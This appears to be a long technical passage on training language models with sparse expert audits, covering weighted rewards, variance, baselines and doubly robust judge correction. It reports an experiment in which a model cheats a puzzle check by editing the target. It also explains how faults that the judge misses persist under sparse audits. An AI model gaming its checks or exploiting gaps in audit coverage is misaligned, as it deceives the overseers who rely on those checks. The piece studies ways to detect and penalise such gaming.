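The weight is also needed when an audit corrects a reward the output has already received, even if every output has the same audit rate. Suppose a test suite gives a reward of 1 to every fix that passes, and an expert who finds a security hole changes that to −1, a correction of −2. With an audit rate of 10 percent and no weight, a fix with a hole receives 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 on average, almost as much as a sound one. With a weight of 10, the correction is −20 when an audit happens, and the average is 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1, which matches the expert's reward. A higher learning rate can't substitute for the weight, because it would enlarge the test suite's reward by the same factor.

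Li and colleagues ran both versions on a number puzzle in which a three-billion-parameter model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can cheat by changing the target in its solution file. The routine check gives a reward of 1.2 for a pass and 0.2 for an honest failure, and an audit that catches a cheat is meant to lower its reward to −0.8. With 28 percent of passing answers audited and no weight, a cheat still gets about 0.64 on average, roughly three times the reward for an honest failure. With the weight, a caught cheat gets −5.94, which brings the average reward for cheating down to the intended −0.8.

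In the last ten of 40 training steps, the model cheated in 50 percent of its answers without the weight and in 0.8 percent with it. The weighted run also used fewer audits, 1,341 against 2,368. But the runs differed in more than the weight. The unweighted run audited whole groups of answers together and divided rewards by the group's standard deviation, while the weighted run did neither. When the team added that division to the weighted run, cheating rose to 19 percent. That is still well below 50 percent, but the division evidently caused part of the original gap.

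## What rare, heavily weighted rewards cost in variance and samples

A training signal can be right on average and still be too noisy to learn from. In the earlier example, the model gives the right answer 20 percent of the time and the expert audits 10 percent of answers. At a learning rate of 1, a single audited right answer adds 8 to the parameter θ, which raises the probability of that answer from 20 to 99.9 percent. The variance of the recorded reward determines how many audits are needed to average out such jumps.

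### The variance of one recorded reward

The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. The recorded reward is Zr/p, where Z is 1 if the expert audits the output and 0 otherwise. Since Z² = Z, and Z averages p, the average of (Zr/p)² is the average of r² divided by p. The average of Zr/p is the average of r, as the proof showed. Therefore

variance of Zr/p = (average of r²)/p − (average of r)²

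Suppose the expert gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and half of all outputs pass. If the expert audits everything, the variance is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. With an audit rate of 1 percent, it is 0.5/0.01 − 0.25 = 49.75, which is 199 times as large.

About half of this variance is avoidable. Every audited pass adds 100 to the total and every audited fail adds nothing, so the total depends on how many outputs happened to be audited as well as on how good they were. If the trainer subtracts 0.5 from the verdict before weighting it, an audited pass counts as +50 and an audited fail as −50. The average reward is then 0 and the average squared reward is 0.25/0.01 = 25, so the variance falls from 49.75 to 25. Subtracting 0.5 after weighting would not change the variance, because it shifts every recorded reward by the same amount.

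Subtracting the average reward reduces variance more when most verdicts are alike. If the expert gives 1 to sound fixes and −1 to faulty ones, and 90 percent of fixes are sound, subtracting the average of 0.8 cuts the variance from 99.36 to 36.

### Audits set the precision

To estimate the pass rate from n outputs, the trainer averages the n recorded rewards and adds back the 0.5. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is √(variance/n). For 10,000 outputs audited at 1 percent, it is √(25/10,000) = 0.05. For 100 outputs, all audited by the expert, it is √(0.25/100), also 0.05.

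| Outputs | Audit rate | Expected audits | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 | 0.005 |

The precision depends on the number of audits, and the 9,900 unaudited outputs in the third row don't improve it. Increasing the precision tenfold requires a hundred times as many audits.

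The same holds for the policy gradient, because the coin doesn't affect the scores. With a baseline b subtracted before weighting, the variance added up over all parameters is

average of [(r − b)² × (length of score)²]/p − (length of ∇J)²

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), a study of the initial training of language models, divides this kind of variance by the squared length of the true gradient to get the gradient noise scale. A batch of that many outputs has as much noise as signal. In the example with two answers and no baseline, the noise scale is 0.1024/0.0256 = 4 outputs if the expert audits every answer. With a 10 percent audit rate, it is 1.2544/0.0256 = 49 outputs, about five of which are audited.

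Gradients for language models are noisy even without spot-checking. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that in training with PPO, the length of the measured gradient shrank in proportion to B^−0.47 as the batch size B grew from 256 to 2,048. A gradient that was nearly all noise would shrink in proportion to B^−0.5, while one that was nearly all signal would keep its length.

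### What larger batches and smaller steps recover

A larger batch reduces noise only because it includes more audits. With a budget of 10,000 audits, a trainer can make 100 updates using 100 audits each, or 10 updates using 1,000 each. The second schedule gives less noisy updates but fewer of them.

Smaller steps also reduce noise but require more audits. A hundred updates at a hundredth of the learning rate move the model about as far on average as one full-sized update, with a tenth of the noise, but use a hundred times as many audits. A lower learning rate can therefore prevent the jump from 20 to 99.9 percent, but it can't extract more information from each verdict.

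### Baselines when few outputs have verdicts

A better baseline reduces the number of audits needed. The ideal baseline depends on the lengths of the score vectors, which take a lot of compute to calculate, so trainers usually aim for the average reward on the prompt. But if GRPO samples 16 answers per prompt and the expert audits 1 percent of them, 85 percent of groups have no verdict, and an audited answer has another audited answer in its group only 14 percent of the time.

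One remedy is to also use rewards from other prompts. In *Shrinking the Variance*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combine the mean reward of the other answers to the same prompt with the mean reward across the other prompts in the batch.

b = (1 − λ) × prompt mean + λ × batch mean

This is a shrinkage baseline, because it pulls each prompt's mean towards the batch mean. It leaves out the reward of the answer it applies to, so the gradient stays unbiased. The best λ is v/(v + s), apart from a factor close to 1, where v is the variance of the noise in the prompt mean and s is the variance of the true average reward across prompts. If pass rates average 50 percent with a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, s is 0.09 and the variance among answers to the same prompt averages 0.16. With two answers per prompt, v is 0.16 and the batch mean gets 64 percent of the weight. With four answers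 it gets 37 percent, and with sixteen it gets 11 percent.

Shrinkage cut the variance of the gradient by 11.2, 17.4, 31.6 and 67.1 percent in four training runs, compared with a baseline that used only the other answers to the same prompt. By the formulas above, the smallest cut is equivalent to having about 13 percent more verdicts, and the largest to having about three times as many. The gains in accuracy were modest. On school mathematics problems, a model with half a billion parameters scored 55.2, 57.3 and 58.9 percent with two, four and eight answers per prompt, each less than one point above the next-best baseline. Every answer in these experiments had a reward. With sparse audits, most prompts would have no rewards to average, so the baseline would usually reduce to the batch mean.

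A baseline can also come from a model that predicts how well the policy will do on a prompt. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, use a frozen value model that bases this prediction on the policy's record on other prompts. They mix the prediction with the mean of a few observed rewards, and rely more on the observed mean when the two differ by more than chance would explain. They prove that an error in the baseline adds to the gradient's variance in proportion to the square of the error. This approach is useful for spot-checking because it provides a prediction even for a prompt with no verdicts.

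PPO's value model, also called a critic, can supply a baseline, and its predictions can also replace part of the reward still to come. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) warns that although this substitution lowers the noise scale, which helps small batches, an imperfect critic can bias the update away from the true gradient, an error that larger batches can't correct.

In the example with varied pass rates, a perfect baseline for every prompt would reduce the variance at a 1 percent audit rate from 25 to 0.16/0.01 = 16. Reducing it further requires a prediction that depends on the output itself, such as a score from a judge that uses little compute.

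### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose one output in 10,000 has a particular serious fault, and an expert audits a random 1 percent of outputs. The expert will see the fault once per million outputs on average. That takes 10,000 audits, and by then the model will have produced the fault about 100 times. The chance that the expert won't see it at all in a million outputs is 37 percent. For a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once, the expert needs three million outputs and 30,000 audits. At an hour per audit, 10,000 audits would take one specialist five years.

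A higher audit rate catches the fault after fewer outputs but takes just as many audits. At 10 percent, the first catch comes after about 100,000 outputs, or 10,000 audits.

The recorded reward remains unbiased, meaning that its average over many training runs is correct, but this is little help to a team that has only one run. If the team trains on 100,000 outputs and audits 1 percent of them, there is a 90 percent chance that it will record no penalty for the fault. In most of the remaining cases, it will record exactly one, with a weight of 100.

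The trainer needs fewer audits to catch a fault if they can guess where it occurs. Suppose it occurs only in payment code, which makes up 1 percent of the work, and the trainer assigns half the audits to that code. The expert then audits 50 percent of payment code and about 0.5 percent of everything else. They catch the fault after about 20,000 outputs and 200 audits, and the penalty has a weight of 2 instead of 100. But estimates for all other work have about twice the variance, and if the fault is elsewhere, the first catch takes about twice as long as it would with uniform audits.

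### Rewards that vary by orders of magnitude

Christiano's reweighting method, mentioned earlier, addresses the related problem that some decisions matter far more than others. A user might pay one cent to change one of an agent's decisions and $10,000 to change another. Christiano notes that if small and large decisions are about equally common, the trainer can ignore the small ones. Their rewards become negligible anyway once all rewards are scaled down enough to keep the large ones from damaging the model.

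The hard case is when low-stakes decisions are so much more common than high-stakes ones that they matter as much in total. Christiano would then oversample the high-stakes decisions and scale down their rewards in proportion. This also makes all rewards about the same size, so an ordinary algorithm can handle them.

The table applies this to audits, with invented numbers. The expert's verdict is scored as plus or minus the stake, and each plan uses 300 audits in total.

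| Stake | Decisions | Expected audits, uniform rate | Recorded reward | Audits, rate proportional to stake | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1,000,000 | 297 | ±3,367 | 100 | ±10,000 |
| $100 | 10,000 | 3 | ±336,700 | 100 | ±10,000 |
| $10,000 | 100 | 0.03 | ±33,670,000 | 100 | ±10,000 |

Under the uniform plan, the expert will probably see none of the largest decisions, and if one comes up, its reward will far outweigh all the others. Making the audit rate proportional to the stake reduces the sampling error in the total reward about fortyfold. This requires the trainer to know the stakes before choosing what to audit, for instance from the size of the payment an agent is about to make.

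Statisticians call this kind of rule Neyman allocation. It takes more samples where the quantity varies more. *DUET* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that also accounts for answer length to decide how many answers a model should generate for each prompt. The number is proportional to the standard deviation of an answer's contribution to the gradient, divided by the square root of the answer's expected length. For audits, the same algebra gives a rate proportional to the typical size of the reward divided by the square root of the time the audit takes, so an audit that takes four times as long should be half as frequent for the same typical reward.

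*DUET* also uses inverse-probability weighting to train language models. When an answer runs very long without reaching a result, the program usually stops it, but with probability ε it lets the answer finish and multiplies its contribution by 1/ε. Hu and colleagues prove that this weighting adds to the variance at most (1 − ε)/ε times the average squared size of those answers' contributions, which is the same extra term that spot-checking produces. In their runs, the addition never exceeded 1.5 times the average square for ordinary answers. But they weighted only the overlong answers, whereas spot-checking weights every reward.

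Christiano is less hopeful about decisions that are both very rare and very important, where the agent has to learn from few examples, however heavily they are weighted. Experience with smaller decisions may carry over, and simulations may expose obvious mistakes. But Christiano thinks nobody really knows how to handle such cases, and expects some fundamental limits along with much room for improvement.

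### Capping and normalizing the weights

Large weights have long been a problem for companies that use old records to estimate how a new system, such as a recommender, would perform. According to *Double Clipping* (2023), an occasional huge weight usually arises because the old system took some actions with a tiny probability. The simplest remedy is to cap the weights, so that any weight above a chosen limit counts as the limit. *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization* (2020) describes the drawback as bias from underestimating the reward.

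In spot-checking, that bias can reverse the direction of training. In the earlier example with two audit rates, patches averaged 0.8 and had a weight of 100, while rewrites averaged 0.5 and had a weight of 10. A cap of 25 cuts the variance for patches from about 99 to about 6. But it also cuts their average recorded reward from 0.8 to 0.2, while rewrites stay at 0.5, so the agent learns to produce more rewrites. More audits would make these averages more precise but wouldn't correct the bias. The cap also shrinks penalties, so if the expert catches a security hole in a patch, the penalty is −25 instead of −100.

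Unlike the companies, a trainer who runs audits chooses the probabilities. A minimum audit rate of 4 percent keeps every weight at 25 or below without introducing bias, but it requires more audits.

The other standard remedy, self-normalization, divides the total by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of outputs. In the earlier case where the coin selected 93 outputs instead of the expected 100, the ordinary estimate was 0.93 times the plain average of the audited outputs. The self-normalized estimate equals that average regardless of how many outputs the coin selected. *Triply Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) describes this estimator as biased but usually more accurate when the weights fluctuate more than the rewards.

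The bias arises because the sum of the weights is itself random, and it shrinks as the number of audits per batch grows. For example, a batch might contain two outputs, one that deserves a reward of 1 and has a 10 percent chance of being audited, and one that deserves 0 and has a 50 percent chance. The true average is 0.5, but among batches with at least one audit, the self-normalized estimate averages only 0.17, because the expert usually sees just the second output.

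*Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) measures the trade-off for a system that ranks 14 items. Self-normalization raised the squared bias of one estimator from 1.05 to 4.04 but cut its variance from 313.7 to 6.5, which reduced the mean squared error of a single estimate by a factor of 30. Training combines many estimates, however, and averaging reduces noise but not a constant bias. If the biases stayed at these values, the two methods would be equally accurate when averaged over about 100 separate estimates, and the unnormalized one would be more accurate over larger numbers.

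### How many verdicts training uses

Published runs show roughly how many verdicts reinforcement learning uses. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report by the AI company Thinking Machines on adjusting models with fewer computing resources, counts 5.3 million graded answers in the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero (10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question). The company's own run on a set of mathematics problems used 320,000 graded answers. The table adds two studies from earlier sections and converts each count into specialist-years at one hour per verdict.

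| Training run | Verdicts | Judge | Specialist-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | automated check | 2,660 |
| Mathematics run by Thinking Machines | 320,000 | automated check | 160 |
| Stories and research plans (Ye and Benton) | about 100,000 | stronger model | 50 |
| Preference training (Asghari and colleagues) | under 20,000 comparisons | simulated rater, through a reward model | 10 |

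Spot-checking alone does not reduce these numbers. With a 1 percent audit rate, matching the precision of 320,000 fully graded answers would still take about 320,000 audits, spread over 32 million outputs. However, the runs may have used more graded answers than they needed, since an automated check takes almost no resources and the teams had little reason to limit them.

Thinking Machines estimates that each graded answer provides about one bit of information, however long the answer is. A pass/fail verdict provides at most one bit, and only when half of the outputs pass. If 99 percent pass, a verdict provides about 0.08 bits on average. If all but one in 10,000 pass, 10,000 audits together provide about 15 bits.

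In *MemReward*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models on a random 20 percent of questions and discarded the rest. Over ten benchmarks, a model with three billion parameters averaged 75.7, against 79.1 with all the labels, and a model with 1.5 billion averaged 62.7 against 70.5. With human preferences as the reward, the larger model scored 57.3 against 63.0. This setup is close to uniform spot-checking with the unaudited outputs dropped, except that the models also saw fewer different questions, which random audits of outputs would avoid.

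Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, kept the unlabelled questions and treated the model's most common answer to each as correct. An eight-billion-parameter model averaged 44.6 across six mathematics benchmarks with all the labels, 36.5 with none and 35.5 with a random 20 percent. The labels failed to help because wrong majority answers on the other questions still earned rewards and misdirected training. The method did not give the true labels extra weight to cancel those errors. Training on the random 20 percent alone worked better than adding the unlabelled questions.

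In both studies, a label is often a reference answer that can grade every response to a question. An expert's verdict on a bug fix or a research plan grades only one output, so providing 20 percent of the labels there would take much more work. None of these studies used specialists who spent an hour on each verdict, and Luo and colleagues leave expert-graded mathematical proofs to future work. Varying the audit rate while holding the number of verdicts fixed would directly test whether training depends on the number of audits as the formulas predict, but none of the studies did this.

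## Correcting a cheap judge with sparse audits

An automated judge can estimate the quality of every output, including those no expert will see. The trainer can use these estimates as the reward and use the audits to correct their errors.

### The doubly robust reward

Let f be the judge's score for an output, r the expert's verdict and p the audit rate. Z is 1 if the expert audits the output and 0 otherwise. The doubly robust reward is

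f + (Z/p) × (r − f)

An unaudited output gets the judge's score. An audited output gets the judge's score plus the residual, r − f, multiplied by 1/p.

The table applies this to the three faulty fixes from the earlier example, with the predictor as the judge and an audit rate of 1 percent. The expert would score each fix −1.

| Fix | Judge's score | Reward if unaudited | Reward if audited | Average reward |
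|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs passwords | −0.9 | −0.9 | −10.9 | −1 |
| Leaks passwords another way | −0.7 | −0.7 | −30.7 | −1 |
| Loses data when two people save at once | +0.8 | +0.8 | −179.2 | −1 |

The agent now gets a penalty for every password leak, audited or not. It still gets an undeserved reward for most fixes that lose data, but the occasional penalty of −179.2 is large enough to outweigh those rewards on average.

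The proof takes one line. For a single output, averaging over the coin toss gives

f + p × (r − f)/p + (1 − p) × 0 = r

The coin doesn't affect the score ∇ log π, so the average gradient is again the one the trainer would get by auditing everything. This holds for any f, however inaccurate, as long as the trainer fixes f before tossing the coin.

The trainer adds the judge's score to the reward for every output and subtracts it, with a weight of 1/p, from the reward for audited outputs, where p is the probability of an audit. The two terms cancel on average, so the judge's score, unlike a baseline, can depend on everything in the output without biasing the training signal.

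### The variance that remains

For a given output, the only random quantity in the formula is Z/p, which has a variance of (1 − p)/p. Averaged over outputs, the coin therefore adds

(1 − p)/p × average of (r − f)²

to the variance that the expert's verdicts would have anyway. At an audit rate of 1 percent, the first factor is 99. Suppose half of all outputs pass, and the expert gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A judge that agrees with the expert on 95 percent of outputs has a residual of 1 or −1 on the other 5 percent, so the mean squared residual is 0.05 and the coin adds 4.95. A constant guess of 0.5 is off by 0.5 every time, which makes the mean squared residual 0.25 and the added variance 24.75.

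The verdicts have a variance of 0.25. With 10,000 outputs and 100 audits, using the judge reduces the standard error from 0.05 to 0.023. Reaching that precision without the judge would take about 480 audits. Most of the information now comes from the 9,900 unaudited outputs, which add nothing to precision under plain spot-checking.

For the policy gradient, each squared residual is multiplied by the squared length of the score vector, so the judge's accuracy matters most on outputs that would move the model's parameters furthest.

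### Why the reward is "doubly" robust

Suppose the trainer divides by p, but the true audit rate is p′. The average reward is then

f + (p′/p) × (r − f)

and its error is (1 − p′/p) × (f − r). If the audit rate is right, the first factor is zero. If the judge is right about that kind of output, the second is zero. Either one is enough, and when both are slightly wrong the error is the product of two small numbers.

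In an earlier example, rewrites deserved an average reward of 0.8 and patches 0.5, but the experts returned half of the selected rewrites unread, so the recorded average for rewrites fell to 0.4 and training favoured patches. With a judge that gives rewrites an average of 0.7, the recorded average is 0.7 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.75, and training favours rewrites again.

The method comes from research on missing data and treatment effects, where researchers often have to estimate both the chance that an outcome is observed and the outcome itself. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse et al., 2025) applies the same formula to estimating the quality of AI systems when some human raters drop out. In spot-checking, the trainer sets the audit rate, so if the experts complete every selected audit, the estimate is correct on average and the judge's accuracy affects only its variance.

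### HyPeR: rare target rewards and plentiful secondary ones

*A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*, the source of the r-IPS formula described earlier, also introduced HyPeR, a method of this kind. In the online-shop example, purchases are the target reward and clicks are a secondary reward.

HyPeR uses two predictions of the target reward. One depends only on the context and the action, such as the customer and the product on display. The other also uses the secondary rewards. The gradient estimate is the sum of three terms, each multiplied by the score:

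1. the first prediction, averaged over all actions the new policy might take;
2. the second prediction minus the first, for the action the old system took;
3. the target reward minus the second prediction, divided by the chance of observing the target and counted as zero when it is missing.

As in r-IPS, the second and third terms are also multiplied by the ratio of new to old probability. To show that the estimate is unbiased, the proof adds up the terms. Averaged over which targets are observed, the third term becomes the true expected reward minus the second prediction. Adding the second term leaves the true reward minus the first prediction, and adding the first term leaves the true reward. If the data come from the current policy, the ratio is 1 and the method amounts to the doubly robust reward, with the second prediction as the judge.

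A second theorem compares HyPeR with r-DR, a method that predicts the target without the secondary rewards. The difference in variance is an average of

(1 − p)/p × (squared error of the first prediction − squared error of the second)

multiplied by the squared ratio and the squared score. This is the same factor as in spot-checking. Secondary rewards therefore help to the extent that they improve the prediction, and the gain is largest when the target is rarely observed.

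The simulations used 2,000 records, ten actions and five secondary rewards, with the target visible in 20 percent of records. Over 100 runs at each setting, HyPeR learned better policies than r-DR at every observation rate tested. It also did better than a naive mixture that used the target where it was visible and a stand-in built from the secondary rewards elsewhere.

The researchers also tried giving the secondary rewards extra influence, which biases the gradient but makes it less noisy. Even when success was measured only by the target reward, the best policies came from putting an average of 48 percent of the weight on maximizing the secondary rewards. With about 400 visible targets, the benefit of less noise evidently outweighed the harm from some bias.

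The second test used records from a video platform where 1,411 users had watched all 3,317 videos. The target was the share of a video's length that a user watched, and the researchers hid 80 percent of these values. HyPeR again did best on the combined objective of target and secondary rewards. But two of the four secondary rewards were computed from the target. One marked videos watched for at least twice their length, and the other marked those watched for less than half. Few judges of bug fixes or research plans would have information drawn so directly from the expert's opinion.

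### Preference training with a few human labels

Two groups extended the correction to generative models in 2026. Both started from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs where the better one is labelled, without a separate reward model.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) computes the DPO loss with an AI judge's labels and then subtracts an estimate of the judge's bias. The estimate is the difference between the loss with the judge's labels and the loss with human labels, averaged over the pairs that have both. If the human-labelled pairs came from a different model, a ratio of probabilities corrects for that.

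They imitated a poor judge by flipping 40 percent of the labels at random, then restored the true label on 20 percent of the pairs. In another test, the judge was a small language model, and a larger one stood in for the human. The two models agreed on 62 percent of pairs. The table gives win rates, using a low-randomness setting for tasks that have one. For film reviews the opponent was the starting model, and for summaries it was a reference response. Rates in different rows are not comparable.

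| Task | Judge | Mixed labels | Corrected labels | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 40% flipped | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 40% flipped | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 40% flipped | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue | small model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction closed about 77 to 92 percent of the gap between mixed and true labels when the errors were random flips, and 60 percent when a real model made them. The 60 percent figure is the better guide to practice, because a real judge's mistakes follow patterns.

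The table has no run on the human labels alone, and the variance formula suggests that such a run might have done better. With 20 percent of pairs labelled and a judge that is right 60 percent of the time, correcting the judge gives a total variance of 4 × 0.4 + 0.25 = 1.85 per pair, while using only the human labels gives 0.25/0.2 = 1.25. The experiment shows that correcting a bad judge is much better than trusting it, but not that using such a judge is better than using the human labels alone.

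Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did include that comparison in *DeDPO*, for models that generate images from text. They prove that their corrected loss is ordinary DPO with altered labels. Each pair starts with the judge's label, and pairs that also have a human label add the residual multiplied by the total number of pairs over the number of human-labelled pairs. This is the doubly robust reward, with labels in place of rewards. If humans label a quarter of the pairs, the multiplier is 4, so a pair that the judge labels 1 and the human labels 0 gets a training label of 1 + 4 × (0 − 1) = −3.

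The experiment used 5,000 pairs, 1,250 of which kept their human labels. The judge, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, agreed with people on about 80 percent of pairs. The table shows PickScore, an automated estimate of how much people would like an image, for two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

| Labels used in training | SD1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
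| 1,250 human and 3,750 from the judge, mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| The same, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

The corrected method matched training on four times as many human labels, though the score differences between methods were small. Over 15 test runs with different random seeds, its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.008 on SD1.5 and 0.009 on SDXL. Its lead over mixed labels was far larger than this variation, but on SDXL it differed from training on 5,000 human labels by only 0.01, about one standard deviation. On a second dataset, the methods scored closer together, and mixed labels scored slightly higher than corrected ones on SD1.5.

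These results are better than expected from the variance formula, by which 1,250 human labels with an 80 percent judge should be worth about 1,470, not 5,000. A run with a worse judge suggests that the labels explain only part of the gain. That judge was CLIP, an older model that matches images to text, and it agreed with people on about half the pairs, no better than guessing. With CLIP, the corrected method scored 22.57 on SDXL, the same as the human labels alone, as expected in theory. On SD1.5 it scored 21.90, almost as much as with Qwen. Since CLIP's guesses couldn't add information about what people like, something else must have raised that score, perhaps the larger variety of training images.

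Adding more pairs without human labels barely helped the corrected method. With about 1,200 human labels, it scored 21.91 with 3,000 such pairs, 21.96 with 38,000 and 21.89 with 98,000. Mixed labels peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 such pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000, so the correction at least prevented the additional judge labels from doing harm.

### Another method with a similar name

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a different pair of safeguards. Every pair of responses in its method has a human label, so there is no audit rate to specify. One safeguard is a preference model, which predicts the response a person would choose. The other is the reference policy, the model that wrote the responses. The method needs the reference policy's probabilities to reweight those responses for the model being trained.

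The estimate combines the preference model's predictions with a reweighted residual, the human's choice minus the predicted one. Xu and colleagues prove that its error shrinks to zero as data accumulate if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct. They checked this on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier in place of human raters so that they could compute the true answer. The classifier would prefer the trained model's review over the reference policy's 68.1 percent of the time. They spoiled the preference model by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and the reference policy by using a model without the relevant training. The error was much smaller when either one was intact, but with both spoiled it was large and hardly improved beyond 800 pairs.

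In spot-checking, this result applies to verdicts that arrive late, which the trainer has to reweight by a probability ratio. A good judge gives some protection against errors in that ratio, but a trainer who stored the old model's probabilities doesn't need that protection.

### Giving a poor judge less weight

An inaccurate judge can add noise. In the pass/fail example, a judge that agrees with the expert less than 75 percent of the time leaves a larger mean squared residual than a constant guess of 0.5. The trainer can fix this by shrinking the judge's scores towards 0.5, replacing f with 0.5 + w × (f − 0.5). The reward stays unbiased for any w that the trainer fixes before tossing the coin. If the judge agrees with the expert on a share a of outputs, the best weight is w = 2a − 1, which lowers the mean squared residual from 1 − a to a(1 − a).

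The table shows how many audits without a judge would give the same precision as 100 audits with one, for 10,000 outputs.

| Agreement with the expert | Best weight | Worth of 100 audits, full weight | Worth of 100 audits, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.98 | 2,016 | 2,032 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 481 | 505 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 125 | 155 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 100 | 133 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 63 | 104 |
| 50% | 0 | 50 | 100 |

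With the best weight, a judge never makes the estimate worse, but it has to be very accurate to save much expert time. A judge that is 80 percent accurate, about the same as the one in the image experiment, saves roughly a third of the audits.

The best weight turns a judge's verdict into a probability. If an 80 percent judge is equally reliable on passes and fails, shrinking its scores toward 0.5 by a factor of 0.6 turns each pass into 0.8 and each fail into 0.2, which are the true chances that the expert would pass the output. Scores that match true frequencies are called calibrated. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that three recent Chinese language models, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, were trained with language-model judges, and that none of their developers reported whether the judge's scores were calibrated. A trainer with random audits can measure calibration directly.

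In practice the trainer has to estimate the weight from the audits. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves, for the related task of ranking models, that with enough data an estimated weight never makes the variance larger than it would be with human labels alone.

Xia and colleagues tested a fixed reduction in the judge's weight in a second method, DIPO, which generates new responses during training. A variant, DIPO+, adds an estimate from the human labels alone, which in effect halves the judge's weight. For summaries, the model trained on mixed labels won 66.2 percent of comparisons, compared with 71.7 percent for DIPO, 77.6 percent for DIPO+ and 85.3 percent for training with all true labels. The improvement from DIPO to DIPO+ is in the direction expected from the table for a judge with 60 percent agreement.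 But adding the two estimates also doubles the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which may account for some of the gain.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *ABC-Align* that no unbiased method of this kind can reduce the variance below S/n, however many outputs the judge scores. Here n is the number of human labels and S is the variance of the part of the human signal that the judge can't predict. In the pass/fail example, S is a(1 − a). For a 95 percent judge and 100 audits, the lowest possible standard error is 0.022, and scoring 10,000 outputs already gives 0.023. The limit also explains why 98,000 unlabelled image pairs did no better than 3,000.

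To get below the limit, Frankel and colleagues apply only part of the correction. They show that the best fraction is

B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the judge's bias. Suppose the 95 percent judge passes 3 percent of outputs wrongly and fails 2 percent wrongly, so that its average is 0.01 too high. With 100 audits, the best fraction is about 17 percent, and the mean squared error of the estimate falls almost sixfold. When they trained models with various fixed fractions, the most accurate ones relied almost wholly on the judge if it was unbiased and applied a partial correction if it was biased. No unbiased setting gave the best result in either case.

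However, this calculation minimizes the error of a single update. Over 100 such updates, the noise averages out but the uncorrected bias of about 0.008 remains, so the mean squared error is about fourteen times that of the full correction. A partial correction also keeps rewarding the model for outputs the judge overrates. Frankel and colleagues re-estimate the fraction at every step, so it rises if the bias grows, but only after the growth shows up in the audits.

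### When the model learns what the judge misses

The number of audits saved depends on the judge's accuracy on the model's current outputs, which change during training. Suppose half of the outputs fail at first, and the 95 percent judge from before catches nine in ten of those failures and makes no other mistakes. Training then raises the pass rate to 90 percent, but the judge misses all the remaining failures and so passes everything. Its mean squared residual is now 0.10, compared with 0.09 for a constant guess of 0.9. The judge therefore no longer reduces the number of audits needed, even though it still agrees with the expert on 90 percent of outputs.

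Failures the judge misses are likely to persist longest. Their doubly robust reward averages 0, the expert's score, just as it does for failures the judge catches. But a caught failure gets 0 every time, whereas a missed one gets 1 unless the expert audits it, in which case it gets 1 − 100 = −99. If 1 percent of outputs in a batch of 1,000 contain the missed fault, the expert has a 90 percent chance of auditing none of those ten, and then all ten receive full reward. The model may therefore produce the fault more often for several updates in a row. As the fault spreads, the expert is more likely to find it. When 20 percent of outputs contain it, the chance of missing every instance in a batch is 13 percent. The penalties then make the fault less frequent, in large and irregular steps.

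For very rare faults, correcting a judge with sparse audits can be worse than plain spot-checking. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 outputs still takes about 10,000 audits to find. If the judge misses the fault, every unaudited output with it gets a reward of 1 instead of the 0 it would get under plain spot-checking.

Old audits can't solve this problem. Suppose the fault appeared in one output in 1,000 when the expert did 100 audits, and now appears in one in five. There is a 90 percent chance that those audits contain no example of the fault, in which case reweighting them can't correct for it. DIPO reweights a fixed set of human labels in this way and caps the weights, and its guarantee requires the true ratios to stay within the caps. Sargent and colleagues prove a similar result for rankings, that random sampling has to continue unless the judge is perfect.

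The average squared residual on recent audits shows how much the judge still helps, so it reveals the decline as it happens. If that average rises, the trainer can lower the judge's weight, improve the judge or audit more. Audits are most useful where residuals are large, so outputs should now be sampled in proportion to the typical size of the residual instead of the reward.

The preference experiments give little evidence about how fast this decline would be. DDPO (Xia and colleagues' version of DPO) and DeDPO both train on fixed collections of pairs, so the model cannot fill the data with outputs that the judge overrates.

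### Fitting the judge to the audits

The audits can also be used to improve the judge, but the proof no longer holds if the same verdicts are used both to train the judge and to correct it. A flexible judge can memorize every verdict it was trained on. The residuals on the audited outputs are then zero, so the correction disappears and the model trains on the judge's scores alone.

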